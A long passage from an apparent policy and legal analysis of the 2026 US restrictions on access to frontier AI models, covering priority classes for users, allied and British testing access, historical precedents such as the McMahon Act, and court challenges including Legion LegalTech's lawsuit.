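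1. National leadership, including communications needed for the continuity of government.
2. Military command, intelligence and attack warning.
3. Public health and safety, including hospitals, police and public utilities.
4. Public welfare and the economy, including the financial system.

An organisation outside the federal government needs a federal sponsor, which could favour those with good connections. But an applicant that disagrees with its priority level can appeal, first within the executive branch and then to the FCC. The rules also limit what telecom companies may disclose about priority lines, so an outsider can know that hospitals are eligible without learning which lines a particular hospital relies on.

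Intelligence agencies have therefore had a place in a public priority ranking for decades, so the government could also publish its priority for a model's computing power. The programme offers less guidance on misuse, because it sets the order in which lines are repaired and doesn't decide who may have a telephone.

### Sharing sensitive records with the people affected

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission holds detailed information about weaknesses in the power grid. It stopped publishing much of this information after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and in 2003 it adopted a procedure for sharing it with people who needed it. Requesters identify themselves, explain why they need the information and sign a nondisclosure agreement. The commission then weighs their need against the sensitivity of the information.

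A party to a case can get a document faster by sending a signed agreement directly to the company that filed it. The company then has five days to hand over the full version, unless someone objects, in which case the commission decides. A group opposing a transmission line can therefore examine engineering details that might help a saboteur, and the commission doesn't have to publish them. Congress later limited each designation of information as critical to five years, though the commission can renew it.

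A similar rule for AI could cover the evidence behind a refusal, a summary of a model's tests or the developer's capacity figures. It could not cover the classified threshold under the June 2 order, because seeing that requires a security clearance and a nondisclosure agreement is not enough. The rule would also do little for public debate, since a hospital's lawyer who read the file could not describe it to other hospitals. But the lawyer could still point out errors to the decision-maker, for example that a supposed foreign owner had sold its shares two years earlier.

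### An illustration: 120 applicants for 50 places

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 120 organisations that each need the same amount of computing power apply to use a restricted model, and the developer can serve 50.

In the undisclosed version, officials and the developer pick 50 organisations and send the other 70 a short refusal or nothing. A water company among the 70 can't tell whether officials distrust it, the developer ran out of capacity or someone misread its application. It doesn't know whether to change its ownership, wait or apply again.

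In the published version, officials first carry out confidential security checks, refuse five applicants and sort the others into four classes. Class A contains services whose failure would endanger life, Class B organisations that maintain software many others use, Class C finance and other essential services, and Class D everyone else. Under the published rules, officials allocate places to the classes in order, use a lottery within a class that is too large and hold back five places for appeals during the first month.

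| Class | Applicants | Places at first | Places after appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: danger to life | 20 | 20 | 21 |
| B: widely used software | 20 | 20 | 21 |
| C: finance and other essential services | 30 | 5 | 8 |
| D: everyone else | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Refused after security checks | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Held for appeals | – | 5 | 0 |
| **Total** | **120** | **50** | **50** |

Two appeals succeed. A company that officials put in Class D shows that 300 small banks run its software, so it moves to Class B. A hospital that failed its security check shows that officials confused it with another organisation of the same name, so it moves to Class A. The other three reserved places go to Class C.

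The undisclosed process might have chosen the same organisations, or better ones, but neither the software company nor the hospital would have known that there was a mistake to correct. Allowing appeals leaves five places, or 10% of the capacity, unused for a month. The developer could lend those places to Class C in the meantime, provided the borrowers accepted that they might lose them.

Published classes would also tempt applicants to exaggerate. Almost every technology company can claim that its software is widely used, so the rules would need a measurable test, such as the number of hospitals or banks that run it. Access would also be of little use to a hospital without security engineers. Aspen Digital's *Expanding Access to Public AI Models* (2025) notes that almost every US utility used revenue from its customers to extend service to rural areas. The equivalent for AI models might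 be to provide small institutions with technical staff and free usage, or to give priority to the vendors that maintain their systems.

### Competitors and substitutes

The most detailed objection to the utility analogy comes from Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. A natural monopoly exists when one firm can supply a market more cheaply than two. If *C*(*Q*) is the cost of producing a quantity *Q*, which two firms could divide into *Q*₁ and *Q*₂, the condition is:

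*C*(*Q*₁ + *Q*₂) < *C*(*Q*₁) + *C*(*Q*₂)

AI seems to meet this condition because training a model is expensive but answering one more question is cheap. Goldstein and Salib reply that training costs are small compared with the market. They cite an estimate of about $1 billion to train GPT-5, against more than $13 billion in expected OpenAI revenue for 2025. Competitors also catch up cheaply. GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train, and by late 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek had trained a better model for just over $5 million, excluding its earlier research. Goldstein and Salib expect followers to keep matching the frontier after about six months. They also argue that regulators who controlled prices and quality would have to guess which technical approaches will succeed, when even leading researchers disagree.

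This is a strong case against setting prices for AI as if it were electricity, but a much weaker one against a duty to treat similar customers alike. Innkeepers and mobile phone companies have both had duties of this kind despite having competitors. In 1993 Congress allowed the FCC to free mobile companies from many common-carrier rules, but kept the duties of reasonable service and non-discrimination and the right to complain. A similarly light duty would leave AI developers free to set their own prices and design their own models.

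Substitutes also matter differently when a list exists for security. A hospital left off the list could use an open-weight model. If that model is as good as the restricted one, attackers can use it too, and there is little reason to keep the list. If it is clearly worse, the hospital has lost something important. Officials can't dismiss the hospital's complaint by pointing to substitutes while also claiming that the restricted model is uniquely dangerous. They could reasonably argue that the substitute is good enough for most defensive work but not for serious attacks, and the test results do show a bigger gap in exploiting flaws than in finding them. But that argument depends on what each applicant needs to do, which is a reason to hear from applicants.

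Competition between developers helps users less when officials influence several developers at once. In late June, a company that officials had refused access to Mythos 5 could not get around the decision by going to OpenAI, because the administration was also approving the users of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some evidence also suggests that customers do not treat open models as equal substitutes. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* cites a finding by researchers at MIT and Georgia Tech that closed models take about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, although open ones are often cheaper and increasingly comparable. Brookings attributes this to lock-in. Customers may instead think the closed models are better, but in either case switching has a downside. Besanson and Celani (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, argue that the scarce resource can be the capacity to run models at scale. If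 so, cheaper training would not remove the bottleneck.

### Fast-changing models and dangerous customers

Electricity changes little from year to year, while Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 with a stronger version within about three months. If developers needed approval to retire each model, they would spend money keeping old and possibly less safe ones online. The Civitas Institute, a research centre at the University of Texas at Austin, warns that heavy regulation may lock in less safe and less capable designs. It also interprets the history of the telegraph differently, arguing that Western Union served the public badly because it faced too little competition.

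These are good reasons not to copy section 214 word for word. A narrower rule could require advance notice when a developer plans to retire a model, but let the developer stop access immediately in an emergency if it explains why afterward. Priority classes should carry over more easily when a release like Mythos 5.1 replaces Mythos 5, because they describe types of users, such as hospitals, instead of models.

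Harm to third parties is the more serious difference. Households rarely use electricity to damage a stranger's property, but a customer might use a cyber model to do so. Ramzanali's proposal applies only to "similarly situated" customers. A verified hospital and an anonymous applicant are not similarly situated, so developers could still check identities and refuse suspicious users. He also supports compulsory government testing before release.

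Telephone law shows how a government can stop a dangerous use and still give the customer some protection. Under the Wire Act of 1961, a carrier must cut off a line when a law enforcement agency notifies it in writing that someone is using the line for illegal gambling. The carrier must first give the subscriber reasonable notice, and the subscriber can ask a court or agency to restore the service. Congress could shorten or postpone the notice for an urgent cyber threat. But gambling is easier to define than a risky customer, and much of the discretion in a system for AI access would remain in the security check. Published classes would constrain how officials share out capacity, but someone who did not make the original decision would still have to review refusals made on security grounds.

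### Captured and slow regulators

Utility commissions have a poor record in some respects. In 2021 the Ohio electricity company FirstEnergy admitted paying $4.3 million to a man who was about to become chairman of the state's utility commission, in return for help once he was in office. He denied wrongdoing and died before trial. Capture is usually less blatant, with commissions relying on companies for information and staff moving between the two. AI companies, as large buyers of electricity, are also learning to deal with commissions. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *The AI Boom and Regulatory Compact Limits* expects them to use their capital and regulatory resources to shape rates and investment plans on their own terms.

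Letting citizens take part does not guarantee that a regulator will listen. After Judge Burger's ruling on the Jackson television station, the FCC held a hearing but renewed the licence anyway, and the court overturned the renewal in 1969. Participation is also slow. The Storm King dispute was settled in 1980, 15 years after the conservationists won the right to be heard. AT&T fought for decades to keep other companies' equipment off its network, until the FCC's *Carterfone* decision in 1968. A frontier model would be obsolete long before cases like these ended.

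Supporters of a user's right to be heard can reply that private allocation is also open to lobbying, which is harder to see. In the FirstEnergy case, investigators could at least compare the payment with the commission's public decisions. Consumer advocates also give regulators a source of information the companies don't control.

The best answer to the concern about speed is to debate priorities before an emergency. The FCC set its rules for priority telephone lines in advance, so nobody has to debate after a hurricane whether hospitals should get priority. Officials could take several months to define classes of AI users, with public comment, and then apply them to a new model within days. They could give the highest classes access first and hear appeals afterwards. Developers would still lobby over the definitions, but they would have less to gain from a body that only ranked users and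 corrected mistakes than from one that also controlled prices and decided which models they could sell.

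## The case for foreign partners as parties to the decision

Utility-style rules would do little for a hospital in Lyon or a water company in Leeds, because American regulators and consumer advocates answer to American customers, and foreigners often have a harder time in American courts. But before the June 12 letter, organisations in more than 15 countries, in sectors such as healthcare, power and water, had access to Mythos to scan their systems, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. An order from Washington can switch off services that such organisations run, or leave their networks open to attackers with better tools. Allied governments, firms and testers therefore want a say before officials issue such an order.

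### Three kinds of access

Foreign organisations want to keep using the models they pay for. Their claim is similar to an American customer's, except that their governments have no authority over the officials who gave the order.

Allied governments want the most capable models so that they can find flaws in the systems of their own ministries and armed forces before an enemy does. On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke of evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

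Public testers such as AISI want access to a model for a short time before its release, to measure what it can do and try to break its safeguards. They don't need to run a service on it. A single institute is easier to secure than a hundred customers, but testers may need deeper access than customers get, such as a version without safeguards. RUSI expects evaluators to need more access as models become more sophisticated.

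Washington could reasonably grant one of these and refuse another. The June letter applied to all foreigners, whatever they wanted the models for.

### The refused exemption and the summits

By June 15 the British government, then under Keir Starmer, was lobbying the White House for an exemption (Ingham, 2026, *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump*). Two days later, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reported Washington's answer as "zero chance".

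Britain had about as good a case as any foreign country, since AISI had tested Fable 5 before its launch and found ways past its safeguards. But an exemption would have been hard to apply to Fable 5, which Anthropic had shut down because it could not check users' nationality in real time. It would have had the same trouble telling a British user from a Russian one. For Mythos 5, which went only to known organisations, officials could simply have put British organisations on a list.

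Leaders at the G7 summit in Evian, France, discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, three diplomatic sources told Reuters. One said that country representatives had raised the idea mainly with Lutnick, on the sidelines of the opening dinner, and another said the partners could be countries or companies. A White House official said only that the president's team was in open communication with allies and was still addressing its security concerns about the model. According to RUSI, the leaders' later meeting with Trump and the AI companies did not cover the directive and produced nothing conclusive. On June 26, Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for some organisations, which Semafor described as US companies.

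The controls ended four days later, but allies remained just as dependent. Before the NATO summit scheduled for July 7 and 8 in Ankara, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that Washington had swung between export controls and wider allied access through Project Glasswing, and that the official programme would barely mention the subject. European institutions had openly demanded access to Mythos, but at first only a few countries, including Britain, could even evaluate it. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that allies could use every capability their adversaries could, provided they moved first. Allies would struggle to move first if another government decided when they could start.

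### The dispute over British testing

In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. It said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners. On September 22 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Trump and Burnham met at the United Nations the same day.

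Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, so it is better sourced than many accounts of the 2026 access decisions. A senior American official gave Politico two reasons. The White House wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models, and it expected to go first "because they're American companies".

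The official also said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. AISI had tested Fable 5 before its June release, so either American testers had gone first then too, or the policy was newer than the official implied. Outsiders can't tell which, because the framework is unpublished.

In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) understood the request to cover the models launched on September 22. If so, British customers may have been able to use them before their government's testers could. Withholding a model from a foreign institute does little to prevent leaks once the public can use it, although the institute might have received a less restricted version than the public did.

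On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), citing the Telegraph, adds that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change and that AISI would see models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI before release. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days. All of these accounts of the reversal rely on the Telegraph's reporting.

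AISI got its access back, but it still cannot legally compel a company to share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that it can no longer take privileged access for granted. Parliament could give AISI that power by law. A developer might then face a British demand for a model and an American request to withhold it, and would probably side with the government that can shut the company down.

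Britain also renewed an AI security partnership with Canada on October 13. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) lists shared information, possible staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The two countries' testing institutes can learn from each other through the partnership, but neither government can supply the other with Mythos.

### Washington's case

American officials have good reasons to be careful about foreign users. Each new organisation brings more employees, contractors and logins, and US investigators have less power to inspect a supplier or arrest a thief abroad. In his June letter, Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models. The reported worry about SK Telecom was a specific example, although there was little public evidence for it and the company could answer only through the press.

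Wanting to secure American systems first is also reasonable. Stanciuc reports that Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified US systems within hours during a government test. Any government would want to repair such flaws before anyone else could search for them with the same model, and friendly governments spy on one another. This justifies a head start with an end date. The argument is less convincing for commercial software, because a British hospital and an American one may run the same program with the same flaw.

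Responsibility is another argument against giving allies a vote. Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies under American law, and American officials would take much of the blame if one of their models helped to black out a city. An ally with a vote could press for wider access and leave the United States to deal with the consequences. Governments, including Britain's, do not normally let foreign customers vote on export licences. This is a convincing argument against a veto but a weak one against giving allies a warning or a hearing, since a mistaken restriction also does harm abroad.

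Consultation would also take time, and each additional government could leak information. Some of those governments regulate the companies. RUSI notes that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access for that reason, even though EU law lets it demand some. Trump has objected more broadly that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to Kommersant. That objection doesn't fit AISI well, because AISI cannot stop a release. Its jailbreak of Fable 5 supported the June restriction better than the Amazon report did, so Washington would lose a source of evidence for its own decisions if it excluded AISI.

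### Fragmentation, and the search for alternatives

RUSI objects to what security scholars call securitisation, in which officials present an issue as a threat so urgent that it justifies exceptional measures by a small group, outside ordinary political debate. RUSI accepts that frontier AI deserves security attention and that tiered access can be sensible, but it criticises officials for increasingly deciding access on security grounds alone, using criteria that outsiders cannot see.

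One result is fragmentation, with each developer and government setting its own access tiers and no agreement on what a tester needs. The EU's Code of Practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate access" without defining it. The label "trusted partner" is also unclear, because two organisations with that label could have very different access to the same model. The other result is exclusion, which affects every country except the United States and may push some of them towards other suppliers.

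Froman described foreigners as choosing between American models they could lose at any time and domestic or open models, largely Chinese, that are a step behind. The risk consultancy RANE warned in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that the restrictions could help Chinese rivals win foreign sales. This would defeat one of Trump's aims. Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* points out that his 2025 AI strategy set out to spread American AI systems around the world.

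Plenty of evidence suggests that countries are hedging. A group that includes BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK has announced plans for a "fully sovereign" British frontier model. The European Commission has proposed a package to promote European AI tools and the computing infrastructure behind them. Singapore's national AI programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen, the most downloaded model family on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. RUSI also mentions Latam-GPT, a Latin American model announced in February.

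But the June shutdown explains little of this. Latam-GPT came first, and the Commission had almost certainly been preparing its package for some time. Downloads are free and include many experiments, while closed models still account for most usage and nearly all revenue. The British model was only a plan when RUSI described it. None of this shows customers leaving American models because of the shutdown, which is unsurprising given that it lasted 18 days.

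A longer exclusion could give an ally reason to switch to a Chinese model. The AI Security Institute found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. If that gap holds, an ally kept from a new American model for a month has little reason to switch. After a year, it could probably download a better model than the one it was refused, and Washington could not disable it. Many defence ministries would still not trust a Chinese developer.

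### What excluding an ally cost in 1946

The United States has cut Britain off from a critical technology before. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the two countries pooled their work on the atomic bomb. Each promised to get the other's consent before using the bomb against third parties or sharing information about it with them. They also set up a joint committee with Canada, and British scientists worked at Los Alamos.

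Roosevelt and Churchill kept the agreement secret, and most members of Congress did not know about it when they passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, usually called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. The law barred the United States from sharing nuclear weapons information with any foreign country, including Britain. McMahon reportedly told Churchill years later that there would have been no act if Congress had seen the agreement.

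In January 1947 British ministers secretly decided to build their own bomb. Britain tested it in October 1952 and exploded a hydrogen bomb in the megaton range in November 1957. Congress then amended the law, and in July 1958 Britain and the United States signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which restored the exchange of weapons information after a break of almost twelve years.

The harm fell mostly on Britain, which had to repeat work that Americans had already done. The United States kept its technical lead, testing its first hydrogen device less than a month after Britain tested its first atomic bomb. Washington's concern about leaks was also justified. Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British team at Los Alamos, had passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union. But he did so before the act took effect, and his arrest in 1950 helped end talks about resuming cooperation.

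Exclusion therefore did little visible damage to American technology, but it did not stop an ally with enough money and expertise from building its own weapons. The 1958 settlement also encouraged others to try, because Congress allowed the closest cooperation on weapons design only with allies that had already made "substantial progress" on their own. Britain regained access partly by showing that it could build weapons without American help.

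In one respect, Britain today would find a frontier model harder to reproduce than the atomic bomb, because the best chips come from American designers and the leading developers spend enormous sums on computing. But Britain now has an alternative it lacked with the bomb, since anyone can download a Chinese open model such as Qwen. Twelve years is also a very long time in AI. An exclusion long enough to make Britain build its own model would probably also give open models time to catch up with the restricted one.

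### China's published draft

On October 16 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

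The June 12 letter, by contrast, cut off access to a service running on the developer's servers, and foreign users learned of it afterward. A company in Nairobi that calls a Chinese model over the internet can read the draft and see that the proposed controls would not affect it, but it can't get the same assurance from the White House framework.

That is a real but limited advantage for the company. China wants foreign customers, so it has a commercial reason to leave online access alone. Publication doesn't prevent officials from pressing a developer in private, and a Chinese firm would have little chance of resisting in court. The draft also already requires exporters of the listed technologies to register in advance until a final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Even so, if Beijing can publish the scope of its controls,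 Washington can hardly argue that doing so is incompatible with national security.

### What kind of voice

Allies could have a say in several ways, and each would have changed something different in 2026.

| Form of voice | What the ally would get | What might have changed in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | A warning to a named contact, no later than the order itself | Some time on June 12 to move essential services to other models | The decision stays the same |
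| Consultation | A hearing before a restriction or within days of it | A reasoned answer to Britain's request for an exemption | Influential countries get more attention |
| Liaison seat | An official inside the body that tests models or selects partners | Britain could have objected to the September request before it went out | Few seats, and strict secrecy |
| Mutual recognition of tests | Each government accepts the other's results | Less reason to argue over who tests first | Shared blind spots |
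| Treaty rights | A binding promise of access or fair procedure | Allies could have challenged a ban that treated them like adversaries | Washington has little reason to agree |

Notice is the easiest to justify. The US already exchanges secret intelligence with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand through the Five Eyes alliance, so it could send them a short warning without publishing anything. South Korea, Japan and most EU members would need another channel. The warning would also have to reach the hospitals and utilities that use the model, or it would help only officials.

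Consultation already happens informally. Britain failed to get an exemption in June but apparently succeeded in October, after a minister lobbied for AISI. A country without a well-known testing institute or a close relationship with the White House might have failed both times. A formal right to a hearing would help such countries most. US surveillance law offers a rough precedent, because it gives some foreigners a form of redress. In an emergency, officials could restrict the model first and hear allies within a week.

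The wartime joint committee on atomic energy was a kind of liaison seat, and it could not prevent the McMahon Act. A modern version would be most useful for choosing defensive users, because a British or Japanese official could vouch for a hospital that Americans had never heard of. But the official would probably have to keep the Americans' reasons for their decisions secret from that hospital, and perhaps from their own parliament, so the ally would know more without being much more able to hold anyone to account.

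Mutual recognition suits testing best. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up institutes like AISI, and that several institutes, including one in the US, use its testing software, Inspect. The British and Canadian governments plan to develop compatible standards so that they can recognise each other's security practices. Full recognition would be a mistake, though. Anthropic said that CAISI's researchers had found its safeguards extraordinarily strong, while AISI's testers got past Fable 5's within hours. If Britain had accepted an American result instead of running its own tests, that weakness might have gone unnoticed until after release. The institutes could share methods and results but keep the right to run their own tests.

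A treaty would protect allies most firmly, but they are unlikely to get one soon. It would need the support of two-thirds of the US Senate, and Washington would probably insist on a national security exception broad enough to permit another June 12 letter. Current diplomacy also has a different purpose. In September more than 20 leaders called for mandatory testing, shared incident reporting and possibly a UN-backed body, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) reports that the US was rejecting any push for regulation at the time. Burnham wants a G20 agreement in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency, to keep AI working for humanity's benefit. The G20 includes China and Russia, so it is a poor place to negotiate who may use a model that Washington is trying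 to keep from both countries.

A bilateral agreement like the 1958 one is more realistic. It could give Britain notice, a hearing within a fixed time and early access for AISI. In return, Britain would follow security rules and let American officials inspect its compliance. Other allies could sign similar agreements. Congress would need to know about them and preferably write them into law. The Quebec Agreement gave Britain little protection once legislators who had never seen it passed the McMahon Act.

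## Who can challenge an access decision in court, and how far do judges test secret reasons?

The five positions disagree about whether courts can judge security reasons, whether controls on software work, and whether anyone can supervise a decision that officials make in secret. If judges can catch a bad security decision within weeks, Congress can let officials act first and answer for it later, but if judges accept almost anything officials tell them, something other than the courts has to limit those decisions. Many people harmed by an access decision would never get a judge to consider the reasons for it.

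### What a claimant has to show

The Supreme Court set out the three parts of legal standing in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992):

- an injury that is concrete, affects the claimant in particular, and has happened or is about to happen;
- causation, meaning that the injury results from the defendant's conduct and not from someone else's independent choice;
- redressability, meaning that a ruling for the claimant would probably repair the injury.

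Losing even a small sum of money, such as the price of a monthly subscription, normally counts as an injury, but anger at a policy does not. A claimant who passes this test must still show that officials broke a law that a court may enforce.

Causation is hard to show when the government gives a company an order and the company's response hurts its customers. The Supreme Court accepted a similar claim in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997). Ranchers and irrigation districts in Oregon sued wildlife officials who had concluded that a federal irrigation project threatened two endangered fish species. Another agency ran the project and decided to hold back the water, but the Court found that the officials' opinion had a "determinative or coercive effect" on that agency. A government letter to a company, backed by criminal penalties, is at least as coercive as that opinion.

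### Why export orders are hard to challenge

Most people who challenge a federal agency use the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). It lets a court set aside a decision that breaks the law or that officials cannot reasonably explain, and it requires the agency to produce the record behind the decision. Under 50 U.S.C. 4821, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the APA's provisions on judicial review and its rules on public notice and comment do not apply to the government's export control functions. A company therefore can't get an export order annulled just because officials ignored evidence or gave no reasons.

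Courts can still hear claims that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress gave them. In *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), a federal appeals court said that courts could hear both kinds of claim under an earlier export law that similarly excluded court review.

Claims that an agency exceeded its legal powers rarely succeed, and in 2025 the Supreme Court compared them to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in American football. A Chinese textile company brought such a claim in *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022) after the Commerce Department restricted exports to it. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, required the company to show a plain violation of a clear and mandatory limit, and the company failed to get a preliminary injunction.

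A claimant might argue that the exclusion does not apply because access to a hosted model is not an export, so Lutnick was not exercising an export control function. The government could reply that every claimant thinks officials have misread the law, and that the exclusion would mean nothing if claimants could avoid it by saying so. That is a good reply, but it becomes weaker the further officials go beyond anything Congress intended.

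The export regulations also allow an appeal inside the Commerce Department, to the under secretary for industry and security. Kessler holds that post, so Anthropic would have been asking him to overrule his own boss.

### Deadlines, withdrawals and foreigners

A case becomes moot, meaning a court can no longer decide it, once there is nothing left for the court to fix. This is a serious problem for anyone challenging an 18-day shutdown. The federal government is immune from most claims for damages over such decisions, so a claimant could usually ask only for the order to be lifted, and Lutnick lifted it himself.

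Courts make an exception for disputes that end too quickly to litigate and are likely to recur between the same parties, and the Supreme Court has treated two years as too short. They will also let a case continue if the defendant voluntarily stopped the challenged conduct but could resume it. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), officials had removed a man from the No Fly List and declared that they would not put him back based on the information they then had. The Court unanimously let his case continue because officials might relist him if he repeated whatever had led them to list him.

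Lutnick promised less than that, because he kept the power to reimpose the licence requirement. The government could instead cite a 2017 case in which the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to an early version of Trump's travel ban after its temporary provisions expired. It could add that newer versions have since overtaken the two models named in the June 12 letter. A claimant would have to persuade the judge that it was likely enough to face a similar order again.

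Foreigners face a further difficulty because the Supreme Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020) that foreign citizens and organisations outside US territory have no rights under the Constitution. The Court ruled against foreign affiliates of American aid groups that had objected to a condition on US funding requiring them to oppose prostitution. Foreigners inside the country do have constitutional rights, and a foreign organisation can acquire some through its presence there. In a 2001 case about an Iranian opposition group, the D.C. Circuit relied on facts such as an office in Washington and an interest in a small bank account.

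### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

The first lawsuit over the shutdown came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a small San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers. Its software team includes Canadians working from Canada. On June 23 it sued the government in the federal trial court in Washington, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The company described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and argued that a company could never regain the ground it lost to competitors during a suspension.

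MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it had built into its platform. Mealey's *Legal Tech Company Wants Access To Anthropic’s Top-Line AI Restored* (2026) calls the company Canadian, but MLex and The Next Web describe it as American. This matters a little, because a company incorporated in Canada would itself have been a foreign person under the letter.

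Legion's main argument was that no statute authorised the order. It made three versions of this argument:

1. **Export law.** Access to a hosted model is not an export under the 2018 act. This is Legion's best point, since it goes straight to whether Lutnick had the power he used.
2. **Informational materials.** The law on economic emergencies bars controls on information such as books and films, and Legion says this covers AI models too. According to the Harvard Law Review, however, Lutnick relied on a provision of the 2018 export act about interim controls on emerging technology. That act has no identical limit, so this argument may miss its target.
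3. **Major questions.** Under this doctrine, the executive needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. Rasser considers this Legion's most consequential argument because the doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February ruling against Trump's emergency tariffs. The government could answer that Congress has at least given it express power over exports of emerging technology.

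Legion asked the court to annul the order and said it would seek a preliminary injunction. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion filed. No ruling seems to have been published by early December, so whether the letter was lawful remains an open question.

Anthropic did not join the suit. It said it was "grateful to the administration for their ongoing partnership" in trying to resolve the matter quickly.

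### Five claimants

The table applies the standing test to five possible claimants. Four would challenge the June 12 letter while it is in force, and the fifth, the hospital, would challenge its exclusion from the trusted partner programme.

| Claimant | Injury | Causation | Would a ruling help? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lost sales; foreign staff locked out | Direct | Yes | Limits on review of export orders; the risk of angering officials |
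| Legion | Lost service; Canadian developers unable to work | Direct for the Canadians, through Anthropic for everyone else | Yes | The same limits, then mootness |
| American-only subscriber | Lost a paid service | Through Anthropic | Very probably | The same limits, then mootness |
| Hospital left off the list | Lost a chance of early access | Hard to prove | Uncertain | No published rule to enforce |
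| British bank | Lost service | Direct | Yes | No constitutional rights abroad |

Anthropic has the simplest case for standing, but also the strongest reasons not to sue. To get its models back and release new ones, it needed the cooperation of the officials it would have been suing. Suing might not have been quicker either. When Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in March, a judge issued a preliminary injunction after 17 days, about as long as the June shutdown lasted. A system that relies on the developer to sue will therefore leave many bad decisions unchallenged.

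Legion has an easier case than a purely American customer because it has Canadian developers, whom Anthropic would have had to cut off even if it had been able to check nationality. A purely American customer lost access because Anthropic had no practical way to separate it from foreigners. The government could say that this was Anthropic's choice, but under *Bennett* the customer could answer that officials forced it with a deadline of less than 90 minutes. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the day after the withdrawal, which is good evidence that a ruling would have helped.

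The hospital has the weakest claim. In *Northeastern Florida Chapter v. Jacksonville* (1993), the Supreme Court accepted that losing a fair chance to compete for a benefit can be an injury, even if the claimant can't prove it would have won. But the contractors in that case could point to a city ordinance that disadvantaged them, while the hospital may not know who turned it down or why. People who suspect secret surveillance have a similar problem proving that it affects them.

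Executive Order 14409 expressly gives the hospital no enforceable rights. Because the order is not an export control, section 4821 would not stop the hospital from suing under the APA, but the hospital would still need to identify a final government decision. Officials could answer that the developer made the choice. A written refusal from a government office would make the hospital's case much stronger, because no statute gives that office a veto over a private company's customers.

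The British bank has standing because the letter covered it directly. It couldn't claim a denial of due process unless it had enough presence in the United States, but it could argue that Lutnick exceeded his statutory powers. Its American subsidiary might be better placed to sue. A US-incorporated company was not a foreign person under the letter, although any British staff without permanent residence were.

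### Two courts on the same company

The best evidence of how judges treat security claims about an AI company comes from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The two 2026 rulings in that dispute concern what the government and its contractors may buy, not who among the public may use a model.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On September 25, a divided D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon in the other case.

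| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252, on military procurement | 41 U.S.C. 4713, from a 2018 act on supply chain security |
| Actions under review | The designation; Trump's ban on federal use; a ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic | The designation under the 2018 act |
| Evidence | A "slim" record | "Ample support" |
| Free speech | Officials punished Anthropic for its criticism | Officials acted over a contract term |
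| Notice | No meaningful chance to respond beforehand | Prompt notice and a fair chance to contest |
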